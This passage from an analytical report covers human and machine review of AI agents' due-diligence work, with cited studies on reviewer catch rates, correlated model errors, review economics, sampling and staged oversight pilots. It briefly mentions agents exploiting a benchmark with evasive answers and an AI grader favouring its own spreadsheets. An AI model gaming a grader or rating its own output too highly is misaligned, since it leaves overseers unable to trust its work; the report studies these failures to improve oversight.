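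Evidence for this step is indirect. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two likeliest answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right but gave no significant benefit when it was wrong. That shows the danger of seeing the answer, but the study didn't test whether answering first reduces that danger. The clinicians in the ear study committed to a diagnosis first, then corrected 384 of their own errors and introduced 46 new ones. No group saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, so the benefit of committing first is unknown.

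### From the memorandum back to the documents

Next, the partner traces the key claims to their sources. These are the claims that affect the price, the client's decision to go ahead or the terms of the contract, and a 40-page memorandum might contain 30. For each one, the partner opens the original and reads the whole clause, including any definitions and exceptions. The agent may have cited a sentence that lets the largest customer cancel, when the next sentence allows this only if the company is sold to a competitor.

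This step has some experimental support. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether a creditor's request for a court judgment meets the legal requirements. The assistant, which linked its findings to passages in the documents, raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by 24% to 34%. The comparison was with no assistant, so the links may account for only part of the improvement.

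Links can also mislead reviewers. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants accepted a wrong answer because they could see evidence beside every claim. One participant objected that citations led the reviewer to follow the agent's path without seeing other sources. For each of the most important claims, the partner should therefore look for a second document that would contradict it if it were false, such as a later contract amendment.

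The partner then recomputes the decisive figures from the original documents, without using the agents' spreadsheet. The acquisition has only a few such figures. The largest customer's $6 million is 30% of the audited revenue of $20 million, and four times that revenue is $80 million. Starting from the spreadsheet would test the arithmetic but not the inputs, and the $24 million came from the inputs.

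No trial seems to have measured how much recomputing helps, but it takes little effort and gives an answer that doesn't depend on the agents. The main risk is that it falsely reassures reviewers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as calculations, and missed an error elsewhere.

Recomputing also wouldn't have exposed the single fly, because the result was about right. To test the method, the partner can change an input and see whether the result changes as it should. If the laboratory had deleted one of the other flies from the data and rerun the agent's analysis, the group average should have moved slightly, but the agent's average would have stayed the same. The partner can add $100,000 to a small customer's invoices in a copy of the accounts agent's spreadsheet. Revenue should rise by the same amount, and if it doesn't,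 the total doesn't come from the invoices.

The fruit-fly case is the only evidence for this step, and the laboratory in that case read the trace instead of changing the input data. Changing the inputs is faster but works only for calculations. To check a judgement such as a severity rating, the partner has to read the agent's working for at least a few of the findings.

### What the memorandum leaves out

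Omissions are the hardest errors to find. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal drafting, distinguishes them from errors that are present in a text, such as an invented citation, which a reviewer can check against the record. The paper argues that nothing in the text points to an omission, and that the only remedy is to redo the work. AI reviewers have the same difficulty. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no AI system found were all omissions.

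Company records in a data room overlap, so the partner can catch some omissions by comparing them with the list of contracts, without reading the other 560. The ledger may show rent payments to a landlord whose lease isn't in the index. The payroll may include staff in a country that the memorandum never mentions, and an insurance claim may reveal a lawsuit. These comparisons won't reveal a clause that an agent overlooked in a contract it did open. To look for such clauses, someone has to read a sample of the contracts in full.

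The partner should also ask for a list of what the agents looked for and didn't find. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study wanted this information, and only the specification, one of the three summaries, included it. The specification's higher score on wrong answers is modest evidence for working from a written list of requirements. The partner should add to that list from their own experience of similar deals, because a list written only by the agents will have the same gaps as their report.

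The last step is to compare the documents with one another, after the partner's corrections, because those can also introduce inconsistencies. The memorandum, the spreadsheet, the list of contracts and the questions to the seller should all give the same revenue, customer names and dates. Searching every file for an old figure takes only minutes. *DeliverBench* showed why this comparison is necessary but didn't measure how well people find inconsistencies.

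### Losing the skill to review

All of these steps depend on a reviewer who knows what a normal lease or a plausible revenue figure looks like. People have traditionally learned this by doing the work that agents now do.

The best-known evidence that experts can lose such skills comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The doctors used it for only some examinations. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

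Critics have pointed out that the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial. The patients examined without AI may have been different in the second period, and the centres were much busier then, which could have made the doctors less thorough. The study also covered only about three months on either side of the change. A drop of six percentage points is large enough to take seriously, but the study can't show that AI caused it. If AI did, the doctors may have lost a habit of attention more than a skill, and a habit might come back faster.

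Juniors may never acquire the skill at all. Experience partly protected the radiologists from wrong suggestions, and in the ear study junior residents were by far the least accurate when they rejected the AI's diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also finds that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. If agents do the work that used to give juniors their experience, a firm may save money now and have fewer capable reviewers in ten years. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* raises the same concern about trainee doctors who use a model just to get answers. So far this is mostly a warning, and confirming it would take years of following trainees.

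Juniors can't rely on their own sense of whether AI is helping them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* tested 185 medical students before and after they used AI on a case. Accuracy improved for 65 and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so students couldn't tell from its perceived influence whether it had helped or hurt. The weakest students gained the most, but the study didn't test what they could do later without AI.

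Some firms have responded by giving juniors time to learn the tools. In 2025, Ropes & Gray began letting first-year associates count about 400 hours a year of AI training and experiments towards their billable-hours target. That should make them better at using agents, but it doesn't replace the experience of reading contracts.

A firm could add practice of that kind on live deals. A junior might read 30 contracts and write their own list before seeing the contracts agent's, then go through every difference with a senior colleague. The firm could also give juniors old reports with planted errors and record how many errors they catch and how many correct findings they change. Reading 30 contracts at 20 minutes each takes ten hours, and a client who knows that agents have already read them may refuse to pay for that time. The firm would then have to treat those hours as a training cost, even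 though the junior will sometimes find a clause that the agent missed.

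## Using AI systems as reviewers

Even well-trained human reviewers can read only a small part of what a firm's agents read and write. At 240 words a minute, one person would need about 2,300 hours to read the 45 million tokens in Harvey's simulated deal. Other AI systems could read all of it, and they already grade many of the tests described above.

### The argument over AI overseeing AI

Emre Kazim argues in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026) that AI systems will have to review other AI systems. Kazim is a co-founder of Holistic AI, which sells software for governing AI systems, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. He says that a single fraud model may judge millions of transactions an hour and that agents leave records too long for anyone to interpret, so people who are nominally in the loop can only explain a failure after the damage is done.

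In *Coordination transparency* (*AI & Society*, 2026), Bohr argues that rules designed for human decisions fail when outcomes emerge from coordination among machines. Bohr calls the result a governance illusion, in which people appear to have control through an interface but can't effectively intervene in the coordination. Bohr proposes four components: logs of the interactions between agents, live monitoring of their coordination, hooks for intervening, and boundary conditions. None of these requires an AI observer, but nobody can read the messages of five agents as they arrive, so in practice software would do most of the monitoring.

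For an acquisition, the volume of work to review is a much better reason to use AI reviewers than speed. Speed is a weak reason because a deal takes weeks and the agents can wait for an answer.

The usual reply is that an AI system can find errors but can't be held accountable for them. The client can't recover an overpayment from a reviewing agent, and no professional body can discipline one. Kazim accepts this, writing that "there is no accountability without humans". He proposes that people set the rules and take responsibility for the outcomes while AI systems do the monitoring. This only works if the people responsible know how much the monitoring misses. Kazim also requires the checking AI system to be independent of the one it checks, which is hard to arrange.

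### Rereading its own draft

The simplest option is to have an agent review its own draft. Grupen and colleagues found that the rate of faultless work was 1.5 points higher for agents that revised after a check, 0.8 points higher for those that ran a check, and 0.3 points higher for those that went back to the source documents after drafting. However, they compared runs after the fact instead of instructing only some agents to review. Claude Opus 4.7 was both the best model and the one most inclined to recheck its work, so part of the gain may be due to differences between models.

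Models are also worse at correcting their own mistakes than at correcting the same mistakes in text from another source. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) puts this blind spot at 64.5% on average, and at 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding a word such as "However" after the mistake made a correction more likely, so the models often had the knowledge they needed.

One remedy is to give the draft to the same model in a new session, with no record of writing it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors in total. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) then gave the same material to models from other companies.

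| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Objections that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, same session | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% |

Reviewing in a new session worked clearly better than reviewing a second time in the old session, but not significantly better than reviewing once in the old session. Song first reported an advantage over the single review too, but withdrew that claim after an audit found one run whose records nobody could verify.

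All of these catch rates are low, though the models date from early 2026 and newer ones would probably find more. Song also matched objections to errors automatically, by line number and keyword, and counted an objection to a real defect as false if nobody had planted that defect. The variation in a single reviewer's results is more worrying. In three runs on the same material, Claude in a new session found 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 errors, so one clean review from such a reviewer is weak evidence that a document is sound.

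### Bringing in a different model

In the first run of each, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two Claude reviews. The mixed pair may have done better mainly because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer than Claude, since GPT-5.4 found 64 errors by itself and two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash was just as different from Claude as GPT-5.4 was, but it found fewer errors than Claude did. A firm should therefore choose a second model first for its catch rate and then for how much it differs from the first model.

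Which model scored highest also depended on the kind of work. Every outside model scored higher than Claude on the tutorials, while Claude in a new session scored highest on code. A due-diligence memorandum is more like a tutorial than code, but still very different from one.

Song attributes about 9% of the outside models' false objections to gaps in the models' own knowledge. Most of these were claims that a real feature or tool didn't exist. A model reviewing the accounts could reject a recent accounting rule in the same way. The partner can't save much time by reading only the objections marked as serious, because the outside models labelled 55% of their false objections major or critical, compared with 70% of their correct ones.

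### Graders with expert criteria

An AI reviewer does better when an expert has written a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, concludes that task-specific rubrics do more than anything else to improve agreement between AI and human graders.

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested how grading criteria affect an AI reviewer's scores for spreadsheets used in acquisitions, loans and similar deals, which took experts an average of 18 hours to build. When the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had only a rough scale written by someone without financial expertise, the correlation between its scores and the experts' was just 0.20. With detailed expert criteria, the correlation rose to 0.62, but the grader still rated AI-built spreadsheets too highly and showed a clear bias towards its own. Inflated scores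 could waste analysts' time, because the experts judged that six of the ten spreadsheets they graded from Claude Opus 4.6 would be quicker to rebuild than to repair.

Under the first test in these rubrics, a spreadsheet fails outright if it takes figures from the wrong year or contains typed-in values but no formulas. A firm could copy this test for its accounts agent.

In *DeliverBench*, an expert and the machine grader agreed on 93.31% of 478 decisions. But Liu and colleagues checked only three projects, all from one agent system, and both the system and the grader ran on GPT-5.6 models. Agreement was lower in *LexRubric* (2026), where a grader agreed with legal experts on 79.36% of decisions, and in *FinResearchBench II* (2026), where three graders agreed with financial analysts 84.8% of the time. The analysts agreed with one another slightly less often (81.1%).

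A grader that agrees with an expert on 93% of criteria couldn't reliably tell a faultless memorandum from one with two faults. A typical legal task in Harvey's benchmark has 60 criteria, so a grader that differed from the expert on 6.7% of them would differ on four per document. Some of those differences would be the expert's mistakes, but the best agent leaves only about two faults per document. High agreement is also easy to reach when most of the work is right. If agents meet 90% of the criteria, a grader that passes everything agrees with the expert 90% of the time.

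Firms can tune a grader on their own examples. Mercor did this to stop its grader from rewarding evasive answers. Bennett and colleagues labelled 1,407 decisions by hand, used most of them to refine the grader's instructions, and held back 354 for testing. The tuned grader was more accurate than the average of three human graders working independently. It also wrongly failed more work, with false negatives rising from 5.3% to 8.0%. On a faultless memorandum with 60 criteria, that would mean about five false objections instead of three. Mercor accepted this increase, which makes sense for a benchmark that agents were exploiting. A firm might accept it too, provided that somebody checks each objection before an agent revises the text.

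A grader must also be able to see the whole file. When Vals AI ran Harvey's tests, the software that passed Word documents to the graders dropped tracked changes, so the graders couldn't see which text an agent had inserted or deleted. A later update made comments visible too. Contracts in a data room often contain both tracked changes and comments.

### Software that only counts and compares

Ordinary software can add up invoices, compare revenue across files and confirm that a cited document exists. It gives the same answer every time, costs almost nothing to run and doesn't share a language model's misreadings. In Harvey's runs, agents that used code to compute or verify evidence scored 0.3 points higher, though this is again only a correlation.

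Confirming that a source exists catches few bad citations. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,140 legal citations by 15 models that had no access to outside sources. Of the citations, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real law that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a law that didn't exist. An existence check would therefore have caught about one bad citation in 29.

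Software can also require each finding to quote its source and check that the quoted words appear on the cited page. This would catch an invented quotation but not the seller's $24 million figure, which does appear in the presentation.

### Why different models make the same mistake

Different models often make the same mistakes, so a firm cannot solve the problem by asking several of them and taking a vote. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A model used as a grader tended to overrate weaker models because it approved wrong answers that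 it would also have given.

The overlap was larger still on Colombian law. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Manrique and colleagues found that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions such a panel is worth:

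effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence implied or contradicted another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that figure above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but people often disagree about these sentences, so some of the errors are debatable.

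Results on other tasks are similar. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecast errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. Panels of graders didn't reliably beat the best single grader on any of the seven sets of tasks in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026).

Disagreement among AI reviewers is more informative than agreement. When the three graders in *FinResearchBench II* split, the human analysts also split in 60.2% of cases. A firm can therefore send split decisions to a person. Agreement doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, because they may share an error. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a way to identify the approvals most likely to rest on a shared error and check those against sources.

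Agents working on the same deal can also share an error because they share a bad input. A reviewing model from another company would have repeated the $24 million if it had relied on the document reader's index. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about consistency checks, since several files can agree on one unsupported figure. Giving the reviewer the original documents, without the index or the draft's reasoning, may matter as much as changing the model.

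### A machine and then a partner

Suppose that a set of draft reports contains 100 errors. A machine reviewer catches 80% of them and a partner, working alone, would catch 60%. If the partner reviews after the machine, the share of errors left is:

errors left = (1 − m)(1 − h)

Here m is the share of errors the machine catches, and h is the share of the remaining errors the partner catches. If the two reviewers' misses are independent, h is still 60%, and 8 of the 100 errors remain (20 × 0.4). If the partner catches only 30% of what the machine missed, 14 remain (20 × 0.7).

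The partner's overall catch rate could be 60% in both cases. In the second, the partner would catch 54 of the 80 errors that the machine catches and only 6 of the 20 it misses. A firm that measured the two reviewers separately would expect both to miss 8 errors, but they would miss 14.

In Song's experiment, two AI models tended to miss the same errors. GPT-5.4 caught 43% of all the planted errors but only 29 of the 94 (31%) that Claude had missed. If their misses had been independent, the pair would have found about 96 errors instead of 85. There seems to be no published figure for an AI reviewer followed by a person. However, the Spanish family doctors described earlier made the same mistake as the AI in 38.8% of cases without having seen its answer, so it would be optimistic to assume that a person's misses are independent of the AI's.

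Either result is still far better than the partner alone, who would leave 40 errors. The gain shrinks if the partner reads less carefully because a machine has already approved the report. In the worst case, the partner finds no further errors and 20 remain.

The calculation also leaves out false objections. In Song's tests, about a third of the objections Claude raised in a new session matched a planted error. A reviewer that caught 80 errors at that rate would raise about 250 objections, and someone would have to dismiss the other 170 without changing correct text.

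### What a firm can hand over to machine reviewers

Software can take over recomputing totals, matching quotations to pages and searching every file for superseded figures, once the firm has tested those checks on old deals. A language model can open each cited page and judge whether it supports the finding, using criteria the partner wrote. The agents can revise their draft in response, as long as they keep a list of the changes and the partner sees any objection they rejected.

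Machine reviewers may be most valuable for work that would take people too long. A person would need about 187 hours to read the 560 contracts that the contracts agent left off its list. A different model could read them all without seeing that list, and if it flagged 25, a lawyer could read those in about eight hours. Machine reviewers have done badly at noticing gaps in someone else's list, but the second model wouldn't have to do that because it would assess each contract independently. Both models could still misread the same unusual clause, so a person should also read a sample of the contracts that neither flagged.

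People still have to decide whether the criteria cover everything that matters in this deal and how much a finding matters to this buyer. The partner also has to decide whether to adopt the report.

Before relying on a machine reviewer, the firm should plant errors in the files of a closed deal and measure how many the reviewer catches and how often it raises false objections. Some of the errors should be omissions, some should be in tracked changes, and at least one should be in the index that every agent reads. The firm should repeat the review several times, because Claude's results varied so much, and test again when either model changes.

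The firm should then measure what share of the machine's misses the partner catches, which takes many planted errors. If the firm plants 50 and the machine catches 40, only ten are left for the partner, too few to reliably tell a 30% catch rate from a 60% one. Leaving 50 for the partner would take about 250 planted errors, spread over several old deals. Until the firm has that many, planning for 14 remaining errors would be safer than planning for eight.

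## Deciding how much human review is enough

A firm could keep adding reviewers until hardly any errors remained, but at some point the extra review would cost more than the errors it prevents. To find that point, the firm needs to estimate how long a review takes, how often the work passes, and how much damage an overlooked error would do.

### Time saved and time spent checking

OpenAI's GDPval test consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each built from a professional's real work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, also calculated how much time an expert saves by giving such a task to a model, reviewing the result and doing the job by hand if the result isn't good enough:

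expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

H is the time the job takes by hand, M is the time the model takes, R is the review time, and w is the chance that the reviewer accepts the result. On 220 of the tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. M is only a few minutes, so it is negligible.

Delegating then saves time only if the reviewer accepts more than 27% of the results (109 ÷ 404). At an 80% acceptance rate, the expected time is about 190 minutes, which is 2.1 times faster than working by hand. Even if every result were acceptable, the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing, so delegating can't be more than 3.7 times faster, however fast the model becomes.

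GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times as fast as the experts, but only 1.12 times as fast when the time for reviewing and redoing work was included. Its work beat the experts' 39% of the time. GPT-4o's work beat the experts' 12.5% of the time, and using it made the job slower.

Scientists describe a similar limit. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. These figures are the scientists' own estimates. Testing a hypothesis can also take months of experiments, so a law firm's backlog may grow much less.

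The GDPval win rates are out of date because they describe models from 2025. A win also means only that an expert preferred the model's document to a professional's, and a document can lose that comparison and still be usable. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losses, only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If that share applied to everything GPT-5 didn't win, about 18% of its work would have been unusable, and the gain would have been 2.2 times instead of 1.12. A winning document can also contain a mistake that no client would accept. A firm should therefore replace w with the share of results its own reviewers accept.

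The comparison also understates the time saved by delegating, because it assumes that nobody reviews the professional's work. If a partner would spend the same 109 minutes reviewing a junior's draft, the job takes 513 minutes without the model. Delegating then saves time at any acceptance rate, and at 80% it is 2.7 times faster.

An expert who dislikes the first result can also ask for another. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate GPT-5's gain at 1.39 times if the expert keeps asking until a result is good enough, assuming every attempt has the same chance of success. Mercor's tests showed that agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, so a second attempt will often help less than this estimate implies unless the expert changes the instructions.

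### The cost of an error that gets through

The formula leaves out what happens when a reviewer accepts something wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't capture the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which made up roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures. A firm can add the missing term:

expected loss = p × (1 − c) × L

Here p is the chance of an error, c is the reviewer's catch rate, and L is the loss if the error gets through.

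A cheap error may not justify a review. If there is a 5% chance that the document reader has mislabelled a file, and sorting it out later would cost $200, the expected loss is $10 without a review and $4 with a reviewer who catches 60% of errors. The average GDPval review cost $86, far more than the $6 a review would save here.

If the $16 million revenue error has a 1% chance of occurring, the expected loss is $160,000 without a review and $64,000 with the same reviewer, so the review is worth $96,000. A second reviewer who catches 30% of what the first missed would reduce the expected loss by another $19,200, enough to pay for several days of work.

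Another check is therefore worth adding only if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. A saving in hours can also be misleading, because a slightly higher risk of a serious error can cancel its value. At an 80% acceptance rate, delegating reduces the average cost of a GDPval task from $361 to about $158. If the error would cost $16 million and review catches it 60% of the time, that $203 saving disappears if delegating raises the chance of the error by one in 32,000.

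Nobody knows the chance of a rare error that precisely. Averages are also a poor guide to a loss that would bankrupt the client, since there would be no later deals to make up for it. The firm pays for the review while the client suffers most of the loss, so a firm that counts only its own costs will review too little.

### What a clean sample proves

For routine work, a firm can estimate the chance of an error by checking a random sample. Suppose a lawyer checks 100 contract summaries and finds no errors. If 3% of all summaries were wrong, the chance of drawing 100 good ones would be about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰). The lawyer can therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, an error rate above about 3%. For error-free samples of 50 or more, dividing three by the sample size gives a good approximation of this limit.

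The limit is higher if the lawyer misses some errors:

| Cases checked, no errors found | Error rate ruled out if the reviewer misses nothing | Error rate ruled out if the reviewer catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Above 14% | Above 23% |
| 100 | Above 3% | Above 5% |
| 500 | Above 0.6% | Above 1% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | Above 0.17% |

Small samples are also unreliable for detecting errors. If 2% of the summaries are wrong, a sample of 20 contains at least one wrong summary only a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰). A reviewer who catches 60% of wrong summaries would find at least one only 21% of the time.

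Random sampling is least useful for rare errors that do great damage. An error that occurs once in 1,000 cases and costs $1 million has an expected loss of $1,000 per case, but a firm would have to review about 3,000 cases without finding one to rule out a higher rate. Checking every case in which such an error could occur is better.

A clean sample is also evidence only about the system and cases it came from. When the provider replaces the model, the old sample becomes weak evidence, even if the new model scores higher on a leaderboard. The same applies when a firm whose sample came from work on ten software companies starts analyzing a bank.

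When errors share a cause, a sample provides less evidence than its size suggests. All 600 contracts in one data room go through the same document reader, so 500 summaries without errors from one deal show that it processed that seller's scans correctly. They are much weaker evidence that it will do the same with the next seller's. A hundred summaries spread over five deals may be better evidence.

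### Loosening review in stages

Regulators have begun to let firms reduce review as evidence accumulates. In October 2026 Nolla Health, a digital health company, began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne. The system treats only adults with mild to moderate acne and can prescribe only approved topical treatments. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and makes the company fully responsible for monitoring.

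ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) lists the stages of physician review in the company's announcement. Two physicians independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

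Accounts of the pilot differ on details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician approving each prescription in the first stage, daily reviews in the second, and review of a weekly sample in the third.

Utah had already let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the pilot's first two stages, and a Healthesystems summary describes the third.

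| | Nolla, new acne prescriptions | Doctronic, renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves first | 100 patients | 250 patients |
| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Up to 500 patients | 1,000 patients |
| Physician reviews a monthly sample | 10%, plus every side effect and escalation | 5–10% |
| Rate of harm that a clean first stage rules out | Above 3% | Above 1.2% |
| Rate of harm that a clean second stage rules out | Above 0.6% | Above 0.3% |

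Doctronic's larger stages make sense because a wrong decision about a diabetes drug can do more harm than one about an acne cream. Nolla's first stage can expose a major fault, but 100 patients without a serious reaction only suggest that the rate is below about 3%. That shows very little, because serious reactions to acne creams should be far rarer. Nolla also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch, according to its medical adviser in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Those cases could support a much lower limit if physicians checked them all and the patients resembled those now using the app.

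The 95% condition is also looser than it sounds. If physicians agree with a system in exactly 95 of 100 cases, their true rate of disagreement could still be 10%. Agreement may also overstate accuracy, because the physicians see the system's choice before they give their own view. The condition would still stop some systems. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of its system's recommendations to renew in the first five months, so the system would have failed Nolla's test. The sample was small, and the state has started its own review.

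The third stage's 10% sample is less likely to catch an error when there are fewer patients, a flaw that a firm could easily copy. If Nolla treats 1,000 patients in a month, the sample contains 100 cases and has an 87% chance of including at least one instance of an error that affects 2% of prescriptions. If it treats 200, the sample contains 20 cases and the chance falls to 33%. A firm should set a minimum number of cases as well as a percentage. Reviewing every side effect helps, but it won't reveal a cream that doesn't work, because a disappointed patient may stop using the app.

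### Sampling at Garfield

In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority faced the same question with Garfield, a law firm that uses AI to help businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. It authorised the firm in 2025. The client must approve every step, the system can't propose case law, and the firm agreed to closer supervision during the launch.

The founder, Philip Young, told Legal Futures in *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* that he was checking every document the system produced and would move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the results. He also told the Law Gazette that checking everything himself wouldn't be viable if the business took off. Solicitor News' *SRA-regulated AI law firm wins first court case* reports that users had started more than 600 claims by 2026.

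It is unclear how far the checking has loosened. In Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, Young says that a qualified solicitor checks each document before it goes out. But Owens (2026), in *A British AI law firm just won a court case*, writes that Garfield prepared every document for a three-hour trial without a human lawyer's involvement. Both could be true if a solicitor checks documents that the system wrote alone, but that check could take thirty seconds or an hour.

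Young wants to sample letters because having a solicitor check one costs more than Garfield charges for it. It charges £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal letter before a claim, while five minutes of a solicitor's time at £200 an hour costs about £17. If 2% of letters contained an error that would lose the claim, and the solicitor caught 60% of those errors, the check would save an average of £6 on a £500 claim and £120 on a £10,000 claim. It would be worth doing on claims above about £1,400.

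These error and catch rates are invented, but the calculation supports concentrating review on larger claims. It also shows that a fault in the standard letter, repeated across hundreds of small claims that no solicitor reads, could cause a greater total loss than any single large claim. Garfield would therefore need to review a random sample of the small claims too, because it couldn't estimate their error rate from a sample of only the riskiest work.

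### More readers for the riskier scans

Breast cancer screening provides the best test of giving riskier cases more attention. In many European countries, two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few of the women have cancer. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard reading or to a system in which AI first gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist then read the lower-risk scans, and two read the highest-risk ones.

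Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, and standard reading detected 73.8%, with no more false alarms in the AI group. Women in the AI group had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, though that difference could be due to chance. An earlier analysis of the trial, cited in ecancer's report on the full results, found that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI.

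The radiologists in the trial did far less reading and found at least as many cancers. Because the AI also marked suspicious areas on the scans, the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from reallocating the readings. But it shows that removing a second reader from most cases needn't make the results worse.

A due-diligence firm can copy the method only if it can tell which contracts are risky. The screening system had learned from large numbers of scans, and radiologists find out what they missed when cancers appear between screenings. A firm has perhaps a dozen deals a year to learn from, and many missed liabilities appear years later or never come to light. It can sort contracts by value, length and unusual wording, but an agent's own severity rating is a less reliable guide until the firm has tested it. In the trial, a radiologist read even the safest-looking scans, so a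 firm that leaves some contracts unread is reducing human review further than the trial did.

### Finding out what the reviewer misses

A firm can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors in the work they review. Ordinary work doesn't reveal this rate, because nobody knows which errors everyone overlooked. A colleague who takes no part in the review changes a date, drops a condition from a clause or removes a contract from the list, and records each change. The reviewer then works as usual. A reviewer who finds 12 of 20 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 60%.

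The same exercise gives an estimate of how many real errors are still in the document. If the reviewer also found nine errors that nobody had planted, and these were as hard to find as the planted ones, then nine is about 60% of the real errors. The document probably had about 15, so about six remain.

Real errors are often harder to find than planted ones, because people plant the kinds they can think of. A misunderstanding that runs through six findings is harder to invent than a wrong date. Some of the best errors to plant are therefore ones that agents made on earlier deals. The firm should also keep a separate catch rate for each kind of error, since a reviewer who finds 90% of wrong figures but 10% of missing contracts would look mediocre on average, when the problem is specific to omissions.

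Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers find 12 of them, the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. If they find 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. A firm can get to 100 by planting a few errors in each review over a year, provided that the agents and reviewers stay roughly the same.

Reviewers who keep finding planted errors stay alert, so they may catch a larger share of errors during the test than they would in nearly clean documents. A firm might plant errors permanently for that reason, but it would have to keep them from reaching clients, either by planting them only in copies or by having the colleague check the final document against the list. The test should also measure the wrong-override rate.

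### A plan for the acquisition

The contracts agent listed 40 of the 600 contracts in the data room and a second model flagged 25 more, which leaves 535 that neither flagged. The times below are estimates, again based on 20 minutes to read a contract in full.

| Part of the work | Human review | Hours | When the firm may reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, debt and price | Recompute every figure from the original documents | 2 | Never because of a clean record alone |
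| The 30 claims that matter most | Trace each to its source | 5 | Never because of a clean record alone |
| Questions to the seller | Read each one and its attachments before sending | 1 | Never because of a clean record alone |
| The ten largest contracts | Read in full | 3 | Never because of a clean record alone |
| The 40 listed contracts | Check each against its page reference | 2 | After 300 entries with no serious error |
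| The 25 that the second model added | Read in full | 8 | If these contracts almost never matter |
| The other 535 | Read a random 60 | 20 | To 20 per deal, after five deals with no errors |
| File names and index labels | Software checks, plus 20 files by hand | 1 | To software checks alone, once errors prove cheap to fix |

The total is about 42 hours, compared with 200 hours to read every contract.

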